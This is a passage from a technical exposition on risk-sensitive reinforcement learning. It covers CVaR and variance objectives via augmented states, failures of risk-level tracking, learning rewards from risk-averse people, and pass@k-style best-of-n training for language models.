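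Ávila Pires and colleagues instead test a grid of values of b across the whole range. They justify this by claiming that changing b by ε changes the best score by at most ε. The claim is false when α is below 50%, since the score can fall at a rate of up to 1/α − 1 as b rises, which is 9 when α is 10%. A grid still works because lowering b by ε never lowers the best score by more than ε.

### Variance as distance from a target

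The variance-penalised mean has a similar formula. For any number c,

E[(G − c)²] = Var[G] + (E[G] − c)²

The right side is lowest when c equals the mean, so

E[G] − λVar[G] = max over c of E[G − λ(G − c)²]

For a fixed c, this is again an expected utility. Completing the square turns G − λ(G − c)² into −λ(G − m)² plus a constant, where m = c + 1/(2λ). The agent therefore tries to get its return as close as possible to the target m.

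In the coin-and-gamble example with λ = 0.5, the best plan is to take the certain 1 after a 10 and gamble after a 0. Its mean return is 6.5, so c is 6.5 and the target is 7.5. After the coin pays 0, the average squared distance from the target is 34.25 for the gamble and 42.25 for the certain 1, so the agent gambles as planned.

The new reward also keeps the risk measure's faults. If the coin pays 10, the agent is above its target and would give up 2.5 to return to it. Under the CVaR reward with b = 5, the agent would instead be indifferent to losing 5 of the 10. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that the CVaR reward can leave several actions tied, and their learning agent picks among them at random. A designer would usually do better to choose the tied action with the highest mean return.

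*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same construction with a general parameter θ in place of b or c. For each θ, it defines an augmented decision process whose state includes the cost accumulated so far.

### What the repair achieves

Let V(π,θ) be the score of policy π when the parameter is θ, and let the risk measure be ρ(π) = max over θ of V(π,θ). Let θ* be the parameter at which the best achievable score is highest. If π is optimal for the augmented reward at θ*, then

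ρ(π) ≥ V(π,θ*) = max over all π′ and θ of V(π′,θ) = max over all π′ of ρ(π′)

The inequality holds because ρ(π) is the highest of π's scores. No policy can exceed the right side, so every policy that is optimal for the augmented reward at the best b or c is also optimal for CVaR or the variance-penalised mean.

The converse can fail, because a policy with the best CVaR may not be optimal at every best value of b. Suppose one policy returns 1 for certain, and another returns 0 with probability ¼ and 2 with probability ¾. Both have a CVaR of 1 at the 50% level. The first reaches this score only at b = 1, where the second scores 0.5. The second reaches it only at b = 2, where the first scores 0. If these are the only policies, both values of b are best, but only one of the two policies is optimal at each.

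This is still much better than the trivial reward, because the designer has to find one number instead of the whole policy before writing the reward down.

But that number depends on the environment. If both sides of the coin pay 0, the best plan at the 50% level is to take the certain 1 every time, and the right value of b is 1. An agent with b = 5 still gambles after the toss, because its reward is the same as before. The target of 7.5 also makes the agent gamble, even though with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalised mean is 1 for the certain 1 and 0 for the gamble.

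Even in one environment, a fixed b or c does not generally order all the policies correctly, because using a fixed value gives an expected utility, which satisfies independence, and neither risk measure does. In the original coin-and-gamble example, b = 5 happens to give the right CVaR ordering because the worst half of runs is always the half in which the coin gives 0.

No value of b reproduces CVaR's ranking of the four deterministic policies in the earlier example, where the agent first chooses between nothing and an even chance of 0 or 10, and then between a certain 0.4 and an even chance of 0 or 2. The two policies that take the certain 0.4 both have a CVaR of 0.4 at the 50% level. To tie them, b has to be at most 0.4, so that neither has any shortfall. But then no policy can score higher than these two, while CVaR ranks taking both gambles above them.

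With a fixed c, each policy's score is too low by λ(E[G] − c)², so policies whose means are far from c rank too low. In the coin toss environment with λ = 4, the best policy is to pick the opposite of the coin, and c is 1. The variance-penalised mean is −0.5 for always picking 0 and −1 for picking at random, but with c = 1 their scores are −1.5 and −1, which reverses the order.

The formulas also show why mixing policies can lower these scores. Two policies can each use their own best b, but a random mixture of them has to use the same b for both, so its CVaR is never above the average of theirs. CVaR is therefore convex in the distribution of the return, not concave as Cherrat and colleagues say, and an agent that maximises it never needs to randomise.

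### The size of the augmented state

Recording the total reward in the state can make the state space much larger. If each of 70 steps gives a reward of 0 or 1, there are only 71 possible totals at the end. But in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's construction, where the agent gains or loses a different amount in each state, the number of totals can double at every step, so 30 amounts can produce more than a billion. Planning therefore remains hard, even though the augmented reward is easy to write down. But if the amounts are whole numbers no larger than 100, 30 of them produce at most 6,001 totals, which a computer can handle easily.

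Whether the state must include the accumulated reward depends on the risk measure. In Cherrat and colleagues' hedging problem, two traders can hold the same assets at the same market prices but have paid different amounts for them. An agent that maximises CVaR needs to know its profit so far, whereas one that maximises the entropic value needs to know only its holdings and the state of the market.

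### Planning with whole distributions

Marthe and colleagues proved that if backward planning ignores the rewards already collected, it can optimise only the mean and exponential utilities, even when it uses full return distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a similar algorithm but add the stock, which tracks those rewards, to the state. For each combination of state and stock, the algorithm stores the distribution of the remaining return. It chooses the action for which the stock plus the remaining return has the best score.

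Their guarantees require up to three properties of the score. The first is indifference to mixtures. If one plan scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it must also do so when chance picks the starting point. This is weaker than independence because mixing may turn a preference into a tie, but may not reverse it. The second is indifference to γ, meaning that multiplying all outcomes by γ never reverses a ranking. The third is Lipschitz continuity, meaning that a change in the distribution changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change.

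| Problem | Properties required | Objectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps, no discounting | Indifference to mixtures | Every expected utility and some other scores |
| Fixed number of steps, discounting | Indifference to mixtures and to γ | Squared distance from a target, or the chance of exceeding it |
| No fixed end, discounting | All three | Absolute distance from a target, or the average shortfall below it |

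Indifference to mixtures and indifference to γ are both necessary. If either fails, there is an environment in which choosing the best-scoring action at each step leads to a worse policy. Nobody knows whether the Lipschitz property is necessary, but Ávila Pires and colleagues show that a similar property is.

In one example, the agent can receive 1 and finish, or receive 0 and face the same choice again. The score is the probability that the discounted return is above 0. Waiting one step looks as good as finishing now because the algorithm assumes the agent will finish at the next step. An agent that reasons this way at every step can wait forever and receive nothing. The average shortfall avoids this problem because it gets worse with each delay.

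CVaR is not in the table because two return distributions can have the same CVaR while a mixture of them has a different one. The algorithm can still find the policy with the highest CVaR by starting the accumulated reward at −b, for a suitable threshold b, and minimising the average shortfall below b. The same approach works for the variance-penalised mean when the number of steps is fixed, because the algorithm can then minimise the average squared distance from a target.

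Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that no reward on the augmented state is equivalent to an objective that is not an expected utility. Their distributional algorithm can go slightly further and optimise a score that is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, provided that the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting. This score treats a 1% chance of a loss and a 99% chance as equally bad, which no expected utility does. The difference affects how policies are ranked, but not whether a reward can lead to an optimal one. An agent rewarded for ending with a total of at least 0 maximises the probability of avoiding a loss, so it finds a policy that certainly avoids one if such a policy exists.

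Abel and Ho describe this work as extending Bowling and colleagues' account of goals to aims such as keeping a return within a given range. The experiments mostly support this use. A neural-network version of the algorithm learned to play the Atari game Pong, and the researchers could make a single trained agent reach different final scores by changing its starting stock. They switched off the random repetition of actions that Atari tests normally include, to make returns deterministic. The Pong result therefore shows that an agent can aim for a chosen total, but it is little evidence of how well the agent handles risk.

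### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

CVaR has a second formula, known as its dual, which contains a minimum instead of a maximum:

CVaR_α[G] = min over ξ of E[ξG]

Here ξ gives each run a weight between 0 and 1/α, and the weights must average 1. They multiply the runs' probabilities, so the formula gives the expected return under the worst probabilities that the limit allows. At the 50% level, the worst weights double the probability of every run in the bad half and reduce the probability of the others to zero.

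This formula keeps the original rewards. In the coin-and-gamble example, the worst weights turn the fair coin into one that always pays 0. In that altered environment, the expected return is 2 for gambling and 1 for taking the certain 1, which are the CVaRs of the two plans. So the dual represents caution by changing the transition probabilities, while Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula changes the reward. But the worst probabilities depend on the policy, just as the best b does, so in general no single altered environment gives the correct CVaR for every policy.

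*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a budget for changing probabilities. Weights that make a next state more likely use up part of this budget and raise the risk level in that state accordingly. In the example, doubling the probability that the coin pays 0 uses the whole budget, so the risk level in that branch is 100%.

Chow and colleagues' 2015 method records this risk level in the state instead of the accumulated reward. The level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the accumulated reward can be any number, so an algorithm can cover the level's range with a modest number of values. Researchers also hoped that one calculation would give the best policy for every starting level.

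### Why tracking the risk level can fail

Hau and colleagues give a counterexample that shows how large this method's error can be. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it chooses between receiving 0 for certain and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it receives 10.

At the 50% level, taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0. If the agent gambles, it loses 50 in 20% of all runs and the other runs in the worst half return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the method that tracks the risk level gives 4.

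As in the earlier example, the error arises because the method chooses actions separately for each set of weights before it finds the worst weights. Here, the worst weights it finds give the first state a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a risk level of 60% there. At that level, the gamble and the certain 0 both have a CVaR of 0, so the overall value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the method breaks this tie in favour of the gamble, it returns a policy with a predicted CVaR of 4 and an actual CVaR of −14.

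Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids this error because it maximises over both b and the policy, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. The dual formula maximises over policies but minimises over weights, so the order can matter. Hau and colleagues prove that tracking a risk level does work for value-at-risk, the α-quantile, because its formula contains a maximum over risk levels.

Godbout and Durand show that the failures others had found occur because the method sometimes overestimates a policy's CVaR when evaluating it. When a policy's actions depend on the risk level, changing the weights can also change what the agent does. The weights that would be worst for the agent's actual behaviour may therefore be unavailable, because they would imply different risk levels and so different actions.

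There is an environment in which no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every starting level. The actions needed for one starting level conflict with those needed for another, and a better algorithm cannot remove this conflict.

An agent that tracks its accumulated reward can use one policy for every risk level. For a given b, the policy minimises the average shortfall below b, which does not depend on the risk level α, so changing α only changes the best b. In the coin-and-gamble example, the agent can gamble after the toss whenever its total is more than 2 below b, and otherwise take the certain 1. This policy gives the best plan at the 50% level if the agent starts with b = 5, and at the 25% level if it starts with b = 1.

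## Consequences for learned rewards and for training on several attempts

In the earlier sections, the designer knew the original reward and the risk measure. Often nobody can write the reward down, so an algorithm has to infer it from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers one from people's choices between outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most IRL models assume the person maximises expected return. If the person is averse to risk, there may be no Markov reward that fits, and the algorithm then returns a wrong one that fits approximately.

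### Caution that looks like a lower value

Suppose someone prefers a certain 0.58 to an even chance of 0 or 2, as a person with an entropic value and β = 1 would. An algorithm that assumes the person maximizes expected reward, and that the outcomes 0 and 0.58 are worth 0 and 0.58 to them, infers that 2 is worth less than 1.16, because half its value must be below 0.58. Given the person's choices between the same outcomes at other odds, its estimate would converge to about 1.14.

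The lower value does no harm when the agent makes a single choice among the same three outcomes, because it is then an ordinary utility and predicts the person's choices correctly. It can cause errors when rewards are added across steps. Suppose the agent can collect either one payment of 2 or two payments of 0.58, with no discounting. The person prefers 2 to 1.16, but the learned reward is 1.14 for the single payment and 1.16 in total for the two smaller ones. The agent therefore takes the smaller total, even though the choice involves no uncertainty. The algorithm has in effect applied a concave function to each step's reward.

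If a person judges gambles by CVaR, assigning a fixed value to each outcome can fail even for single choices. At the 50% level, a certain 1 ties with a 75% chance of 2 and a 25% chance of 0. If 0 has a value of zero, then 1 must be worth three quarters as much as 2. But a certain 1 also ties with an even chance of 1 or 2, so 1 and 2 must be worth the same. An algorithm that allows for occasional mistakes in the person's answers will treat at least one of these answers as partly noise.

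All of this assumes that people compare gambles. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, observe that preference queries often show a person two fixed trajectories, whereas a robot's action can lead to many outcomes. A person who compares two completed runs has no risk to consider. The algorithm may learn the value of 2 correctly, but it learns nothing about the person's caution, so an agent that maximises the learned reward will take the even chance of 0 or 2 that the person would refuse.

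The two kinds of query could be combined. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a complete ranking of trajectories that are sure to occur determines a Markov reward up to scale and an added constant, provided the discount factor is not very low. Once the reward is known, choices between gambles can reveal the attitude to risk.

### Learning the attitude to risk

Lazzati and Metelli study the second of these steps. They take the reward as known and assume the person maximises E[U(G)], the expected utility of the total reward, where U is an increasing function that the algorithm has to find. Their example is a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing, and to gamble if they have already earned €1,000. Standard IRL models cannot represent this difference, because in them behaviour depends only on the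 current state.

Observed behaviour usually leaves U uncertain. If we set U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, preferring a certain 0.58 to an even chance of 0 or 2 shows only that U(0.58) is at least 1. Someone offered a 70% chance of 2 instead, which has an expected utility of 1.4, would give up the 0.58 if U(0.58) were 1.1 but keep it if U(0.58) were 1.7. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utilities which fit the same demonstrations can predict different behaviour when either the transitions or the rewards change. Demonstrations from several environments narrow the range of possible utilities. Those from a deterministic environment give no information about U, because the person takes the highest total. Learning the reward and U together is harder, and Lazzati and Metelli leave that problem open.

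Expected utility is itself a strong assumption. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) repeats the well-known objection that, under expected utility, slight caution over moderate amounts implies absurd caution over large ones. For example, someone with exponential utility who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

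*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that the expert judges each option against a set of distorted probability distributions, called a risk envelope. CVaR fits this description, as its dual formula shows. The algorithm has to find the boundary of the set, and it speeds this up by choosing situations in which the expert's response is likely to reveal a new part of the boundary.

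### A test with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong risk attitude. In their simulation, a robot moves among pedestrians and chooses one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times and recorded five features of each outcome: the distance to the nearest pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features.

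Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which losses count for more than gains and people overweight rare extreme outcomes. In the more risk-sensitive of two versions, losses count three times as much as equal gains, and a 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of about 12%. Reweighting probabilities violates the independence axiom, so no reward can exactly reproduce the preferences of the users who followed prospect theory.

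One learning algorithm assumed expected utility, while the other assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters along with the reward. Tung and colleagues measured regret, the value the user loses when the learned model picks the action, in scenes not used for training. Over five repetitions, each algorithm did better with the users it was designed for. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory algorithm's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility algorithm's regret stayed higher.

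This is weaker evidence for misread rewards than it may seem, because regret depends on both the learned reward and the rule for weighing outcomes. An algorithm with a perfect reward could still have high regret if it weighed rare collisions differently from the user. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones would separate these effects. The matching algorithm also had an advantage it would not have with real people, because it assumed the exact formula that generated the data. Tung and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

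### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for each state and action as random and infer its whole distribution. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's mean return is at least as high as the learner's. Their method, DistIRL, looks for a reward distribution under which the expert's return is at least as high at every quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The learner's policy maximises a risk measure that the designer fixes in advance, by default CVaR at 5%.

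In a small grid world, a risk-averse agent could walk to either of two goals, one with a reliable reward and one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL recovered both goals and the high variance at one, while a Bayesian method that matches only means missed the variance. But DistIRL could infer the variance only under the assumption that the agent was risk-averse. If the agent were assumed to be risk-neutral, a lower mean reward at the variable goal could explain the same nine choices.

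The larger tests used three simulated walking and running robots. HalfCheetah, for example, has a 10% chance of losing 70 points of reward at each step when it runs too fast. Wu and colleagues trained experts with a CVaR objective, recorded ten demonstrations from each and compared the average returns of four methods over five repetitions.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
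| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions without inferring what the expert wants. It beat both ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL, which assume that the expert maximises expected return. Part of the gap also comes from Offline ML-IRL's model of the environment, which Wu and colleagues trained on data from risk-neutral behaviour. With ordinary, deterministic rewards, Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231 on HalfCheetah, well above DistIRL's 7,779.

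DistIRL also does badly if the designer chooses the wrong attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues tested it with Wang risk measures, which range from risk-seeking to risk-averse. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 3,439 with a strongly risk-averse setting, 2,670 with a nearly neutral one and 445 with a strongly risk-seeking one. They do not claim to recover the true reward uniquely, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

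When the designer chooses CVaR and the algorithm learns only the reward, errors in the learned reward for rare bad outcomes matter more. An error in the value of the worst 5% of runs changes CVaR at the 5% level 20 times as much as it changes the mean. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies this problem when someone may have flipped a limited number of the preference labels, and allows for the flips by widening the range of rewards that count as plausible. People have usually seen the worst outcomes least often, so the labels for those outcomes most need checking.

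### Scoring a model by its best attempt

Developers of language models often use an objective that favours risk. If a program can check the answers, for instance by running tests on code, a user can request k attempts and needs only one to succeed. Developers call the chance that at least one attempt succeeds pass@k. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

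More generally, an objective can score a policy by the expected value of its best result in n attempts. An even chance of 0 or 2 then scores 1.5 with n = 2, while a certain 1 still scores 1. This is the mirror image of Ruszczyński and Zhang's measure, which takes the worst of N draws. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected best result as

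E[max(R₁, …, Rₙ)] = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u^(1/n)) du

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the reward from one attempt. Without the exponent, the integral would be the mean. The largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 has the same distribution as u^(1/n), so the exponent shifts weight towards the high quantiles. For the even chance of 0 or 2, the square root of u is above ½ whenever u is above ¼, so the integral is ¾ × 2 = 1.5.

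A reweighted average of quantiles like this is a distortion risk measure. CVaR is another, with all its weight on the lowest quantiles. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the expected best of n is not an expected utility. It violates independence, as an example with n = 2 shows. A certain 1.5 ties with an even chance of 0 or 2, but when each is mixed equally with a certain 0, the scores are 1.125 and 0.875.

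### Two prompts

Suppose a model faces two equally likely prompts and gets two attempts at whichever one it receives. Each policy can be written as a pair of success rates, one for each prompt. The policies (1,0) and (0,1) each solve one prompt every time and the other never, so both have a pass@2 of 0.5. The policy (½,½) has a pass@2 of 0.75. Under any reward for a single attempt, the expected score of (½,½) is the average of the other two policies' scores, so it cannot rank above both.

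This is also a case of Skalse and Abate's result on multiple objectives. They showed that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only if it ranks policies the same way as some weighted sum of them. Here each reward is for success on one prompt, and pass@2 is not equivalent to any weighted sum of these rewards.

The three policies have the same overall success rate, so a single attempt at a random prompt has the same distribution of outcomes under each. Pass@2 distinguishes them because both attempts use the same prompt. The objective applies the best-of-two measure to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. It is therefore risk-seeking within a prompt, but its value is higher when success is spread evenly across prompts.

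The ranking of two models can also reverse. On two prompts, a model with success rates of 0.9 and 0 succeeds on 45% of single attempts, and a model with a rate of 0.4 on both succeeds on 40%. But the first model's pass@2 score is 0.495 and the second's is 0.64. Pass@2 is the better guide if the user can check the answers, but a user who reads only one answer is better off with the first model.

With one prompt and pass/fail grading, both objectives rank policies the same way, because 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises with p. With both prompts, (1,1) is the best policy under either objective. The choice of objective matters when training doesn't reach that policy, or when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. If answers get graded scores instead of pass/fail, the ranking can change even with one prompt. An even chance of scoring 0 or 1 is worse on average than a certain 0.6 (0.5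 against 0.6), but better on the best of two attempts (0.75 against 0.6).

### Training for the best attempt

An ordinary reward can express pass@k if it applies to the whole batch of attempts instead of to each one. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a training rule from this by treating the n answers as a single action and crediting each answer with how much it raises the best score in the batch. With pass/fail grading, an answer gets credit only if it is the only one that passes. On average, the updates follow the gradient of the expected best score.

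Across many batches, the rule acts like a reward that changes during training. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so with k = 2, an improvement on a prompt has a weight of 2 when the model never solves it, 1 when it solves it half the time, and almost 0 when it nearly always solves it. With k = 8, the weight at p = ½ is only 1/16. A large k therefore directs training almost entirely to the prompts the model usually fails.

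Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, apply the same idea to problems with many steps. An agent usually cannot return to a state to try again, so they estimate the value of each action and calculate the expected value of the best of m hypothetical choices. The formula also works when m is not a whole number. On a set of simplified Atari games, their algorithm did better than a standard one with a bonus for random behaviour, and it did best with m between 1.2 and 1.4.

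### When the reward itself is uncertain

With one prompt, several attempts can still change the best policy if nobody knows which reward is right. Suppose a user is equally likely to want answer A or answer B, but the prompt does not say which. A model that always gives A satisfies the user with probability 0.5, however many attempts it makes. One that picks at random succeeds at least once in two attempts with probability 0.75. These probabilities are the same as for two prompts, but here no policy can always succeed in both cases, because a higher chance of A means a lower chance of B. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when the possible rewards are equally likely and each is satisfied by a different answer, the even mixture is the only optimal policy for any n of at least 2. As with rock, paper and scissors, no Markov reward for a single answer can make an even mixture the only optimal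 policy.

If the user wants A with probability 0.75, the best policy for two attempts gives A with probability 0.75 on each attempt. For three attempts, that probability falls to about 0.63, because the extra attempt lets the policy try the less likely answer more often with less risk of never giving A.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained the small language model Gemma 2B on mathematics problems with eight automated judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer. The model had no information about which judges were correct. Their method handled the wrong judges better than both training on the average score and cautious methods that used the lowest score or subtracted the judges' standard deviation from the mean. It also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Pass@k suits a method that trains for the best of several attempts, so the AIME result does not show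 that the method would help a user who receives only one answer.
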